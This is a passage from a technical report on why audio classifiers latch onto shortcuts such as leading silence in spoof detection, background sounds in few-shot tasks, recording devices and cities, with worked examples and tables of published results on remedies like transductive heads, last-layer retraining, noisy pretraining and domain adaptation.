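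Whisper's results suggest that self-supervision has an advantage over pretraining on transcripts, perhaps because a model that only has to recognise words can discard subtle details of the sound. But the comparison is not controlled, because the encoders differ in size and pretraining data, and Lopez and colleagues had to modify Whisper to accept 3.5-second clips instead of 30-second ones.

They may also have weakened the shortcut by training on random 3.5-second excerpts, many of which would miss the opening silence. When Müller and colleagues used random 2.4-second excerpts, their LSTM's EER on untrimmed clips rose from 8.3% to 19.1%, probably in part because the excerpts did not always include the silence.

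Training data also mattered a lot. With their later training settings, Lopez and colleagues reduced the EER on In-the-Wild from 5.8% to 2.1% by distorting the training clips and adding fakes from 28 other speech generators, without changing the encoder. The same additions raised the EER on a sample of ASVspoof 5 from 10.9% to 19.3%. Most of the errors there were on genuine speech, which had often been heavily compressed.

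In *ASVspoof 5*, a later paper on the results of that challenge, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) agree that self-supervised encoders improve detection across many datasets. But they consider direct comparisons with other detectors unfair, because the pretrained encoders have learned from far more speech, which may include recordings used to make the fakes. The challenge therefore had separate categories for detectors trained with and without outside data.

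### How both findings can hold

A detector can rely on silence and still have plenty of other evidence. The EER can be converted into a rough measure of how much is left. If the scores of genuine and fake clips follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d = -2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{EER})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Real scores fit this only approximately, but it allows a fairer comparison than ratios of error rates. The next table applies it to four detectors trained on untrimmed clips. The first two faced the ASVspoof 2019 test data and the last two the 2021 telephone clips.

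| Detector | Self-supervised | $d$ with silence | $d$ without silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| WavLM Base, layer 4, frozen | yes | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| RawNet2, one of the 2021 baselines | no | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| XLS-R, 300 million parameters, fine-tuned | yes | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The two older detectors lost about 2 standard deviations of separation and had less than 1 left. The self-supervised detectors still lost a substantial 1.5 and 1.1, but kept more than 2.5. Most of their advantage comes from the speech. Pretraining gave them a much better representation of the speech cue, and training on labels then taught them to use silence too, because it was available and predictive.

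The comparison most relevant to what causes shortcuts is between the two WavLM classifiers at layer 4. They share a frozen encoder and differ only in whether silence was trimmed from their training clips. When silence was removed from the test clips, the classifier trained on untrimmed clips lost 6.3 points, while the one trained on trimmed clips lost 0.6. Trimming the training data therefore removed most of the dependence on silence that remained after self-supervised pretraining.

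## Does the encoder or the classifier head cause reliance on background sound?

In the WavLM experiment, most of the reliance on silence came from training the head. If reliance on background sound also comes mostly from training the head, changing the head may be enough to fix it. But encoders may instead blend foreground and background so thoroughly that no head can separate them.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues built the SpurAudio benchmark to study this kind of failure. They mixed each of 38 kinds of foreground sound with four unrelated backgrounds, using the formula from the start of the report with the background 8 dB quieter. Coughing, for example, comes with wind, a vacuum cleaner, a thunderstorm or dripping water. Annotators rated 50,116 mixtures for how easily they could tell the two sounds apart, and kept 16,378.

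### Learning a class from five examples

SpurAudio tests few-shot classification, in which a classifier learns new classes from a handful of labelled clips. Each test uses five of eight sounds reserved for testing, such as a crow, a chainsaw and a pig. The classifier receives one or five labelled clips of each sound, then labels ten new clips of each. In matched tests, the new clips of a class have the same backgrounds as its labelled clips. In mismatched tests, they have different backgrounds, which may also appear with other classes.

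A common head for this task averages the embeddings $z_i$ of a class's $K$ labelled clips into a prototype $c_k$, and compares each new embedding $z$ with every prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i, \qquad P(k\mid z) = \frac{e^{-d(z,\,c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(z,\,c_j)}}$$

Here $d$ is a distance, usually the Euclidean one.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a cough and −1 for a crow, and the second is 1.5 for a vacuum cleaner and −1.5 for rain. All the labelled coughs come with a vacuum cleaner and all the labelled crows with rain, so the prototypes are (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5). A new cough with a vacuum cleaner lies on the cough prototype, and the head assigns a 97% probability to cough. A new cough in the rain lies at (1, −1.5), which is 3 away from the cough prototype and 2 away from the crow prototype, so the head classifies it as a crow with 73% probability.

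The encoder in this example represents both sounds correctly and does not encode any link between coughs and vacuum cleaners. That link exists only in the labelled clips, and averaging those clips builds it into the prototypes. The encoder contributes to the error by making the background a large component of the embedding.

### Large encoders lose accuracy too

Abu Ayoub and colleagues attached the prototype head to several large, frozen pretrained encoders. The table shows accuracy with five labelled clips per class, where random guessing would score 20%.

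| Encoder | Main form of training | Matched | Mismatched | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | pairing recordings with written descriptions | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 |
| AST | labels | 95.9% | 87.4% | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | following instructions about audio | 94.7% | 85.0% | 9.7 |
| AudioMAE | reconstructing hidden parts of spectrograms | 93.1% | 80.0% | 13.0 |
| BEATs | predicting discrete labels for hidden patches | 89.3% | 77.0% | 12.3 |
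| wav2vec 2.0 | identifying hidden stretches of speech | 50.8% | 39.2% | 11.6 |

The three encoders pretrained by masked prediction had the largest drops, so this kind of self-supervision gave no visible protection. But the encoders also differ in size, architecture and training data. wav2vec 2.0 was pretrained on speech, which rarely includes sounds like chainsaws, while the labels and descriptions used to train AST and CLAP probably covered most of the test sounds. AudioMAE-AS20K may not be purely self-supervised, since its name suggests further training on a small labelled part of AudioSet.

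Comparing accuracy drops in percentage points may also overstate AudioMAE's sensitivity to background sound. Its error rate rose from 7.0% to 20.0%, while CLAP's rose from 4.7% to 13.0%. Both rates nearly tripled, so AudioMAE may just make more mistakes of every kind.

Some of those mistakes may come from compressing each clip into a single vector. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025) tested frozen encoders on AudioSet's small labelled subset, first with a linear head on one summary vector and then with a head that matches every spectrogram patch against learned patterns. The second head raised mean average precision from 8.4% to 22.3% for the purely self-supervised AudioMAE. *BAT* (2026) attributes the large gap between frozen and fine-tuned audio encoders to the way heads pool the patches. That seems slightly too strong, because the better head in *Unmute the Patch Tokens* closed only 63% of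 the gap for the encoder EAT. The AudioSet tests were also in-distribution, so the better head could be using more of the background sound too.

A four-layer network with a prototype head, trained on SpurAudio's own training classes, scored 71.9% in matched tests and 61.2% in mismatched ones. Adding the self-supervised method SimCLR reduced the gap from 10.7 points to 5.9, but it also lowered both scores, to 59.6% and 53.7%. SimCLR made its pairs by masking parts of the same spectrogram. Both versions kept the same background, so the pairs did not train the network to ignore it.

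### More examples can widen the gap

With one labelled clip per class instead of five, CLAP's drop was only 3.8 points and AudioMAE's was 10.9. The extra examples improved accuracy in the mismatched tests from 85.2% to 87.0% for CLAP and from 68.4% to 80.0% for AudioMAE. Accuracy improved more in the matched tests, which therefore exaggerated the benefit of the extra examples. Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tried up to ten examples with smaller networks, and found that the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy widened and then levelled off.

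Averaging explains much of this. Random differences between the clips of a class average out as the number of clips grows, but anything the clips share stays in the prototype. If they share a background, adding clips makes the prototype a more precise estimate of the foreground and background together.

A mismatched test could also be harder because the new backgrounds mask the foreground more. To check this, the researchers tested some of the few-shot methods on new clips with no background. If masking were the whole problem, these clips should have been the easiest. The methods did better on them than on clips with mismatched backgrounds but worse than on clips with matched ones, so a familiar background was helping. Unfamiliarity may have slightly lowered scores on the clips without a background, since every labelled clip had one.

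The gap also grew when the backgrounds were louder. In a stricter version of the test, every background in a class's labelled clips also appeared in the new clips of all the other classes, and accuracy fell further for every method. This fits reliance on the background better than a general difficulty with new sounds.

### Length and direction

Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They argue that backgrounds mostly change the length of an embedding vector rather than its direction. They compared clips with and without a background in 15 versions of the four-layer network, each trained with a different few-shot method. In the version trained with a prototype head, adding backgrounds cut the average length from 83.3 to 58.7. The cosine similarity to the average direction of the clean clips in the same class fell only from 0.938 to 0.928, which means the angle grew from about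 20 to 22 degrees. Cosine similarity fell by at most 0.025 in any version.

A Euclidean head can misclassify a clip when the background changes only the length of its embedding. Suppose that the prototypes for a cough and a pig are (10, 2) and (4, 4), and that a background shortens a cough's embedding to (5, 1). The embedding still points in the same direction as the cough prototype, but the head classifies it as a pig because it is 3.2 from the pig prototype and 5.1 from the cough prototype. A head that compares directions would classify it correctly, because its cosine similarity is 1.00 to the cough prototype and 0.83 to the pig prototype.

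The example works only because the prototypes differ in length. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

$$\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert c_k\rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

The first term is the same for every class. If all the prototypes have the same length, the nearest is always the one at the smallest angle $\theta_k$, however short the new embedding is.

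The length measurement also doesn't match the result it is meant to explain. It compares clean clips with mixtures, but in both kinds of test the labelled clips and the new clips are all mixtures, with the background at the same relative level. If every mixture's embedding were shortened equally, neither score would fall relative to the other. To explain a difference between the scores, some backgrounds would have to shorten the embedding more than others, and the averages over all mixtures don't show whether they do.

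A head that ignores the embedding's vector length allows a more direct check. Baseline and Baseline++ both train a small classifier on the labelled clips, but Baseline uses linear scores while Baseline++ uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. The table gives their drops in points with five labelled clips per class.

| Encoder | Linear head | Cosine head |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 12.7 | 6.0 |
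| ResNet12 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| ResNet18 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| CLAP | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| AST | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| AudioMAE | 12.2 | 12.2 |

The cosine head halved the drop only for the four-layer network, the one on which the researchers had measured lengths. Even there, it scored lower than the linear head in the mismatched tests (59.2% against 63.1%). With the large encoders, its score fell by 8.7 to 12.2 points, about as much as the linear head's or slightly more, so length can't be the main reason for those drops. Abu Ayoub and colleagues accept that backgrounds also change the direction in the deeper ResNets, but they still attribute the large encoders' results to length.

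Other research also finds that the direction of an embedding encodes acoustic conditions. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) trained small models that reliably predicted reverberation, loudness and spectral content from frozen CLAP embeddings. They also found a direction in the embedding that corresponds to reverberation, and CLAP's embeddings of written descriptions of acoustics align with it. Reverberation isn't a background sound, but a cosine head would be exposed to it in the same way.

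### A head that sees all the test clips

One head did remove most of the drop. Proto-LP, which Zhu and Koniusz (2023), in *Transductive Few-shot Learning with Prototype-based Label Propagation by Iterative Graph Refinement*, developed for images, is transductive: it labels all the new clips together instead of one at a time. It starts from the usual prototypes and assigns every clip $i$, labelled or not, partly to each class $k$:

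$$a_{ik} = \frac{e^{-\lVert z_i - c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z_i - c_j\rVert^2}}$$

It then links clips that share a prototype, spreads the known labels along these links, moves each prototype towards the clips that now seem to belong to it, and repeats the process.

| Encoder | Prototype head, mismatched | Drop | Proto-LP, mismatched | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 87.0% | 8.3 | 95.7% | 1.8 |
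| AST | 87.4% | 8.5 | 95.1% | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 85.0% | 9.7 | 96.7% | 1.5 |
| AudioMAE | 80.0% | 13.0 | 95.1% | 2.4 |
| BEATs | 77.0% | 12.3 | 85.7% | 6.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 39.2% | 11.6 | 36.6% | 11.1 |

For the first four encoders, this is good evidence that the embeddings contained nearly all the information needed to recognise the foreground, and that the simpler heads used it badly. AudioMAE did about as well as AST, so its larger drop with the prototype head didn't mean its embeddings had lost information about the foreground.

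Abu Ayoub and colleagues credit Proto-LP's success to its insensitivity to embedding length. But its formula uses squared Euclidean distance, which depends on length unless the software rescales the embeddings first. A simpler explanation is that the new clips let the head adapt to how each class sounds with the new backgrounds. If most coughs in the rain are already nearest to the cough prototype, the prototype moves towards them, and the remaining coughs then become nearest to it too.

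Moving the prototypes can also reinforce a mistake, as it would in the two-number example, where the coughs in the rain all start out nearest to the crow prototype. This may have happened with wav2vec 2.0, where the prototype head got only 39.2% of the mismatched clips right and Proto-LP did slightly worse. Access to all the clips is also not enough by itself, since BPA, another transductive method, lost 9.5 to 12.3 points on the first four encoders.

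Deployed classifiers often can't process clips in batches. A program that listens for coughs on a hospital ward has to judge each sound as it comes. A survey that analyses a season of bird recordings could use batches, but they wouldn't match SpurAudio's, which always hold ten clips of each class. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, varied the class proportions in tests on photographs. One leading transductive method, PT-MAP, lost about 17 to 20 points and fell below heads that label one image at a time. Proto-LP holds up better, but its accuracy also drops. With one labelled photograph per bird species, Zhu and Koniusz report 90.1% accuracy on balanced batches and 82.2% on unbalanced ones, where the next best method scored 75.7%.

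*Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) argues against another assumption in such benchmarks, that the classes in the batch are known in advance and exactly match the labelled ones. A recorder in a forest will pick up many sounds outside the labelled classes, and these could shift the prototypes away from their correct positions.

### Retraining only the head

A head can also learn to ignore the background from a few well-chosen labelled examples, without any change to the encoder. If the labelled clips in the two-number example had paired each animal sound equally often with each background, the prototypes would have been (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The cough in the rain would then lie 1.5 from the cough prototype and 2.5 from the crow prototype, and the head would classify it correctly.

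*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) turned this idea into a method for image classifiers, called Deep Feature Reweighting. It has two steps:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the confounded data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set of data in which the correlation does not hold.

On standard image benchmarks, such as one where the background predicts whether a bird is a waterbird, this retraining matched or beat more elaborate methods. It took only minutes on one graphics processor for large networks trained on photographs. In these cases the encoder evidently kept enough of the harder cue for retraining to work, even though learning from confounded labels could have led it to discard that cue. This differs from the supervised encoders that Shi and colleagues trained on perfectly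 correlated images.

There seem to be no direct tests of this recipe on audio, but two experiments come close. Bolaños and colleagues froze their encoder and trained only a small head and the weights given to the encoder's 12 layers, so any difference between their paired classifiers must come from the training clips. When speech was absent, the classifier trained on liquid without speech did much better than the one trained on liquid with speech, so the encoder had preserved the sound of the liquid well enough for a head to use it. For the other four sounds, recall differed by only 0.03 to 0.06, which is within the margin of error. The WavLM experiment gave a similar result for silence.

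Neither experiment shows that a small corrective set would be enough. The better head in the liquid experiment was trained on about 400 clips per class, and the researchers had excluded speech from those clips instead of balancing it across the classes.

Retraining also requires knowing what the shortcut is, because it needs a group-balanced set, with every combination of class and shortcut equally represented (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer. Retraining on selected features from all layers improved accuracy for the worst-performing groups on several image benchmarks.

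For the clinic, collecting a balanced set is a smaller version of the second view's remedy, because the clinic can still train the encoder on its first collection. The set can't be too small, though, because many encoders produce 768 numbers per recording, and a linear head trained on fewer recordings than that can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The clinic would need to restrict the head's weights and test it on more people from both rooms.

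## Does self-supervision protect against noise and unfamiliar microphones?

In the SpurAudio tests, the background misled classifiers because it had appeared with a different class in the labelled clips. Noise unrelated to the labels can also lower accuracy by hiding the task cue, as when traffic drowns out a distant bird. Noise can harm pretraining too, because an encoder trained mostly on unlabelled recordings of wind and waves may learn mainly about those sounds.

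Most of the experiments below add the same noise to every class, so they test robustness to domain shift. A model that does well on them can recognise speech through noise, but it might still use noise as a shortcut if noise predicted the label.

### Recognising keywords in noise

In *Noise-Robust Keyword Spotting Through Self-Supervised Pretraining*, Mørk, Bovbjerg and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to recognise which of 35 words a person said in a one-second clip. They kept the labels for a fifth of the training recordings and used the rest as unlabelled audio.

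Their pretraining method, Data2Vec, uses two copies of a network. The teacher receives the whole clip, and the student receives it with parts hidden and learns to predict the teacher's internal output for those parts. As in BYOL-A, the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. In a denoising version, the student's clip often has noise added while the teacher's stays clean, so the student learns to predict the teacher's output for clean speech from a noisy version.

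The table gives the smallest model's accuracy under babble and café noise, neither of which appeared in training. In the runs with noisy labelled data, half of the labelled clips had other kinds of noise added.

| Pretraining | Labelled clips | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | clean | 37.6% | 54.8% | 66.1% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| None | half noisy | 51.7% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
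| Clean speech | clean | 46.1% | 64.3% | 75.7% | 85.5% | 88.7% |
| Clean speech | half noisy | 62.9% | 74.8% | 80.8% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Noisy speech, clean targets | half noisy | 64.8% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 87.6% |

At signal-to-noise ratios above 5 dB, the pretrained model that had received only clean speech did better than the supervised model trained with noise. The two were level at 5 dB, and the supervised model was ahead at 0 dB. Mørk and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone can make a model more robust.

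The first and third rows show that pretraining removed 33% of the errors in clean speech, 21% at 5 dB and 14% at 0 dB. This suggests that pretraining made the model better at recognising words in general, and that the advantage shrank as the noise hid more of each word. Training with noise also lowered the supervised model's accuracy on clean speech by three points, which helped the pretrained model to overtake it.

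The pretrained models had learned from five times as many recordings in total, so some of their advantage may come from the extra speech. An earlier speech recognition experiment seems to avoid this problem. In *A Noise-Robust Self-Supervised Pre-Training Model Based Speech Representation Learning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) appear to have used the same 100 hours of audiobooks for pretraining and fine-tuning. The table below gives word error rates for the models they fine-tuned on noisy speech.

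| wav2vec 2.0 pretraining | Babble, 5 dB | Babble, 20 dB | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Clean speech | 58.3% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Noisy speech | 47.4% | 23.5% | 13.5% |
| Noisy speech, clean targets | 41.0% | 19.2% | 12.3% |
| Noisy speech from another noise collection, clean targets | 46.2% | 22.3% | 14.3% |

Pretraining on clean speech removed 44% of the errors in clean conditions but only 18% in loud babble, much like the keyword results. Adding noise to the pretraining audio hardly affected results on clean speech but cut errors in loud babble by a further 19%. Clean targets helped in both conditions.

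In the last row, the pretraining noise came from a different collection than the fine-tuning and test noise. The model still did better in babble than one pretrained on clean speech, but its error rate at 5 dB was 46.2%, compared with 41.0% when the noise matched. That 46.2% was only 1.2 points lower than the error rate with ordinary pretraining on matching noise, so the choice of noise mattered about as much as the choice of targets.

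### Equal gains in clean and noisy speech

Bovbjerg, Østergaard and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Robust Target-Speaker Voice Activity Detection Through Self-Supervised Pretraining*, studied a detector that decides moment to moment whether a particular person, someone else, or nobody is speaking. They pretrained a small network on about 960 hours of audiobooks to predict the clean spectrum 30 ms ahead from noisy audio. They then fine-tuned it on about 100 labelled hours, which were the only speech used to train the supervised baseline.

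Pretraining raised mean average precision by 2.15 points in clean speech, 2.18 points with the kinds of noise used in training and 2.21 points with café noise, which was held out of training. If pretraining had specifically taught the network to cope with noise, the gain should have been clearly larger in noise. Detectors also score lower in noise, so the same gain in points closes a smaller share of the gap to a perfect score. Pretraining therefore made the detector more accurate in both clean and noisy speech, which is useful, but these figures do not show that it made the detector specifically more robust to noise.

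The results at −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech, are a slight exception. The gain there was 2.63 points with familiar noise and 2.48 with café noise. With familiar noise, the improvement in recognising that nobody was speaking rose from 1.64 points in clean audio to 3.06 at −5 dB, while the improvement for the target speaker fell from 2.86 to 2.23. Learning to predict clean speech from noisy speech may have helped the network distinguish speech from loud noise, but it helped less with distinguishing one voice from another.

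### When noise fills the pretraining data

Nearly every second of a speech collection contains something useful to learn from, but underwater recordings are mostly waves, wind and silence. In some underwater collections, animal calls take up less than 5% of the time. *Drowning in Noise* uses recordings from the Watkins Marine Mammal Sound Database to examine how this scarcity affects pretraining.

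The researchers pretrained separate BEATs encoders on 1,240 hours of unfiltered tapes, on 30 hours of excerpts that people had selected for containing calls, and on AudioSet, which contains no marine mammals. They then tested how well each encoder recognised 31 species. In the table, the targets for the hidden patches come from the random, fixed codebook of the first BEATs round.

| Pretraining audio | Hours | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
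|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.6% | 77.9% |
| Unfiltered tapes | 1,240 | 43.1% | 79.4% |
| Louder half, chosen by software | 613 | 47.5% | 90.6% |
| Excerpts with calls | 30 | 72.0% | 91.2% |
| AudioSet | 5,388 | 65.5% | 93.2% |

With a frozen encoder, pretraining on the 30 selected hours scored 29 points higher than pretraining on the full 1,240 hours of unfiltered ocean recordings, and even AudioSet scored 22 points higher. In Robust wav2vec 2.0, unlabelled audio from the test domain helped a great deal, but almost all of that audio was speech. The ocean results fit better with Perch 2.0, which transferred to whales after training mostly on birds.

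The loss explains much of this. Masked prediction adds up the losses on all hidden patches with equal weight, so if calls fill a share $p$ of the patches, the average loss is

$$L = p\,L_{call} + (1-p)\,L_{noise}$$

With $p = 0.05$, lowering the average loss on noise by 0.1 reduces the overall loss as much as lowering the average loss on calls by 1.9. Training would therefore do little to make the encoder learn about calls until it had learned whatever it could about noise.

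Noise produced more varied targets for the encoder than the selected excerpts did, although ocean noise sounds monotonous and might seem quick to learn. The researchers measured this variety as entropy, which was 5.04 bits for the unfiltered tapes and 4.32 bits for the selected excerpts. They conclude that the encoder wastes capacity on modelling variation that has nothing to do with animals.

The entropy figures don't quite establish that. They measure how varied the targets are, but some of that variety may be impossible to predict from the visible patches. The encoder could then learn nothing from that part, and the noise would mostly dilute the useful training signal without taking up capacity. Training a larger encoder, or training for longer, would help distinguish the two explanations. The model pretrained on the selected excerpts also had a larger batch size, so it processed twice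 as much audio per step for the same number of steps, but this is unlikely to account for 29 points.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 11.8 points because it trains the encoder itself on species labels, which pushes it to represent the calls. But fine-tuning without pretraining reached 77.9%, so pretraining on the 1,240 unfiltered hours added only 1.5 points.

Selecting the right audio automatically is hard. In a separate test, the best of four detectors found 40% of the calls while marking 69% of the timeline. Using it to keep the half of each recording with the most detected sound raised the linear probing score by only 4.4 points with the random targets. With targets from a tokenizer already trained on AudioSet, the same filtering raised the score from 42.8% to 63.1%, about two thirds of the way to the 73.7% from human-selected excerpts. The paper's conclusion that automatic filtering falls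 well short of human selection therefore depends heavily on the choice of targets.

### Unfamiliar microphones

The annual DCASE challenges (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) have tested classifiers on unfamiliar devices for years. The task is to recognise the kind of place where a recording was made, such as a park, a tram or an airport. The latest results are from 2025, because DCASE replaced the task with *Heterogeneous Audio Classification* in 2026.

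*Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) reports that four real devices recorded the scenes in parallel. Because every device recorded the same places, the microphone does not predict the scene. A drop in performance on a new device is therefore ordinary domain shift, with no confounding between microphone and scene.

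The organisers also simulated ten devices. They took a device's impulse response $h$, its output when it receives a single click, and convolved the main recorder's audio with it:

$$x_{new} = h * x$$

Competitors can do the same to their training clips, so that the network trains on the same scene as it would sound through many microphones. Several teams did this with a public collection of impulse responses.

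A cheaper method, Freq-MixStyle, needs no impulse responses. A microphone's fixed pattern in the logarithmic spectrogram shows up in the average level of each frequency band. The method replaces part of these statistics with those of another clip:

$$\tilde x_{f,t} = \big(\lambda\sigma_f + (1-\lambda)\sigma'_f\big)\,\frac{x_{f,t}-\mu_f}{\sigma_f} + \lambda\mu_f + (1-\lambda)\mu'_f$$

Here $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ are the mean and standard deviation of band $f$ over time, $\mu'_f$ and $\sigma'_f$ are those of the other clip, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The clip keeps its original label, so the network learns to rely less on the average spectrum. The drawback is that the average spectrum also describes the scene, such as the low rumble that a bus has on any microphone.

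In the official results from DCASE (2025), the winning system had an accuracy of 64.1% on devices that appeared in training and 56.2% on devices that did not. The organisers' baseline had 55.4% and 49.0%. These averages combine very different devices, which the next table shows separately.

| Devices | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Main recorder, in training | 64.8% | 70.6% |
| Two consumer devices, in training | 58.6% | 65.2% |
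| Three simulated devices, in training | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Four simulated devices, new | 49.4% | 58.3% |
| One consumer device, new | 47.5% | 47.5% |

On simulated devices, the winner scored only three points lower when the device was new, and the baseline less than one point lower. On the one new real device, the winner did no better than the baseline, although it was ahead by 6 to 11 points on every other device. Another entry reached 53.0% on that new real device, so the recordings themselves did not prevent a higher score.

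A likely reason is that an impulse response describes only a fixed filter. Real devices may also compress or clip loud sounds, or suppress noise, like the phone that seemed to replace pauses with digital silence. One device is too few to settle this, but the result suggests that tests on simulated microphones can make a system look more robust than it is.

Self-supervision's contribution to the winning system is hard to isolate. Karasin, Olariu and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific External Data Pre-Training and Device-Aware Distillation*, trained a small network to imitate larger ones, including BEATs. They also pretrained on a second collection of labelled scenes, mostly from Korea. Schmid and colleagues report that this pretraining raised the accuracy of two convolutional networks by 3.4 and 6.1 points but barely helped BEATs or the supervised transformer PaSST. The extra variety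 may have helped the two transformers less because they had already learned from AudioSet.

### When the city gives away the scene

The winner did as well in new cities as in familiar ones, at 62.1% and 61.4%, but a baseline tested on another scene collection did much worse in new cities. Kawamura, Sera and Ono (2025), in *Evaluation of Low-Frequency Restriction, Pitch-Shift Augmentation, and Average Pooling*, split a Chinese collection into two halves with no city in common and trained on each half in turn. The baseline classified 89.0% of held-out recordings from the training cities correctly, but only 38.5% of those from the other cities. Guessing among the eight scenes would get 12.5%.

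In this collection, the type of scene is correlated with the city. The recordings from Shangrao are all of buses, those from Jinan of construction sites, and those from Liupanshui of restaurants. A network trained on the half that includes Liupanshui can identify restaurants by recognising the city, but every restaurant in the other half is in Xi'an. Accuracy on restaurants was 89.0% in cities heard in training and 1.0% in new ones.

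Restaurants may also sound different from city to city, so a shortcut may not explain the whole drop. But a score so far below chance means that the network consistently gave restaurants some other label, which difficulty alone would not explain well. Kawamura and colleagues raised the score in new cities to 47.3% by averaging over time, shifting the pitch of training clips and keeping only the lower frequency bands. The remaining gap of 44 points is far larger than any in the DCASE results, where the device did not predict the scene.

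### OpenL3 and YAMNet

In *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022), Srivastava, Wu and colleagues compared a self-supervised encoder, OpenL3, with a supervised one, YAMNet. OpenL3 learned by judging whether a sound and a video frame belong together, and YAMNet learned from AudioSet's labels. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings of city sounds, then tested it on recordings altered with filters to imitate cheap microphones, volume changes to imitate distance, and added reverberation.

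Filtering did more harm than volume or reverberation. OpenL3's accuracy fell more steeply than YAMNet's but was higher even at its lowest. The researchers call OpenL3 more robust, but as with Data2Vec, it would be safer to say that it started out more accurate and remained so.

Removing high frequencies changed OpenL3's embeddings more than the researchers expected. They suspect a shortcut in its self-supervised task. Videos compressed to a low bit rate tend to lose high frequencies in the sound and show artefacts in the picture, so an encoder could match sound to picture by the signs of compression in both. The difference in sampling rates is a simpler contributing cause. OpenL3 received audio sampled at 44.1 kHz, while YAMNet received audio sampled at 16 kHz, which contains nothing above 8 kHz. The mildest filter cut everything above 8 kHz, so it removed a large part of OpenL3's input and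 almost nothing from YAMNet's.

### Making devices indistinguishable

Domain-adversarial training, the reversed-gradient approach that failed on the bird recordings, can also try to remove the microphone from the embedding. A second head, the discriminator, learns to tell which device made a recording, and the encoder learns to make that impossible. In the version that Dileep, Sharma and Rajan (2026), in *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, used, the encoder and the scene classifier minimise

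$$E = \sum_{\text{labelled}} L_y - \lambda \sum_{\text{all}} L_d$$

while the discriminator maximises it. $L_y$ is the cross-entropy for the scene, $L_d$ the cross-entropy for the device, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Dileep and colleagues trained on labelled recordings from one device and unlabelled recordings from the target device. The table averages accuracy over five target devices.

| Encoder | Training device | New devices, no adaptation | New devices, adversarial training |
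|---|---|---|---|
| PaSST | 84.5% | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| DcaseNet, pretrained on DCASE data | 72.2% | 56.7% | 69.7% |
| Small network, trained from scratch | 61.2% | 24.5% | 31.5% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy for DcaseNet and less than half of it for PaSST. For the small network, it raised accuracy on one device from 25% to 55% but lowered it on two others. The researchers used no augmentation, so the results don't show whether simulated microphones would have worked as well.

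In *Acoustic Domain Shift in Spoken Language Identification*, Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with ordinary training on varied audio. They fine-tuned a large self-supervised encoder to recognise 126 languages and tested it under conditions absent from training. MMD, an alternative to adversarial training, penalises differences between the average embeddings from different conditions. The table gives accuracy on one of their two test collections.

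| Training audio | Everyday noise | Low-bit-rate speech codec |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.5% | 61.8% |
| With babble | 88.2% | 68.1% |
| Clean, babble and clipping | 88.9% | 68.7% |
| The same three, with MMD | 88.9% | 70.1% |
| The same three, adversarial | 89.0% | 68.6% |
| The condition being tested | 89.4% | 92.2% |

Self-supervised pretraining on a very diverse collection did not make the encoder robust to the codec, and neither MMD nor adversarial training helped much. Derrida and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from exposure to diverse conditions. Their figures support the narrower conclusion that it came from having one training condition that resembled the test. Babble alone gave nearly all of the benefit in everyday noise. Nothing in the mixture resembled the codec, and accuracy on it stayed more than 20 points below what training on the codec achieved.

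Adversarial training probably worked better for Dileep and colleagues because it used unlabelled recordings from the target device. In the language experiment, the encoder could only learn to ignore differences among the training conditions.

The method can do harm when the domain predicts the label, as it does in the humming room. Suppose that half of the clinic's recordings come from each room, and that 95% of people in the humming room and 5% in the quiet one are patients. If the embedding contains nothing about the room, the detector has to label the same share $q$ of people as patients in both. Its average error is then at least

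$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|q-0.95| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|q-0.05| \;\geq\; 0.45$$

So even if the voice revealed the disease perfectly, the detector could be right at most 55% of the time on these recordings. Removing all information about the room would also remove most of the information about the disease. The DCASE recordings avoid this problem because every device recorded the same scenes.

### Training for the worst group

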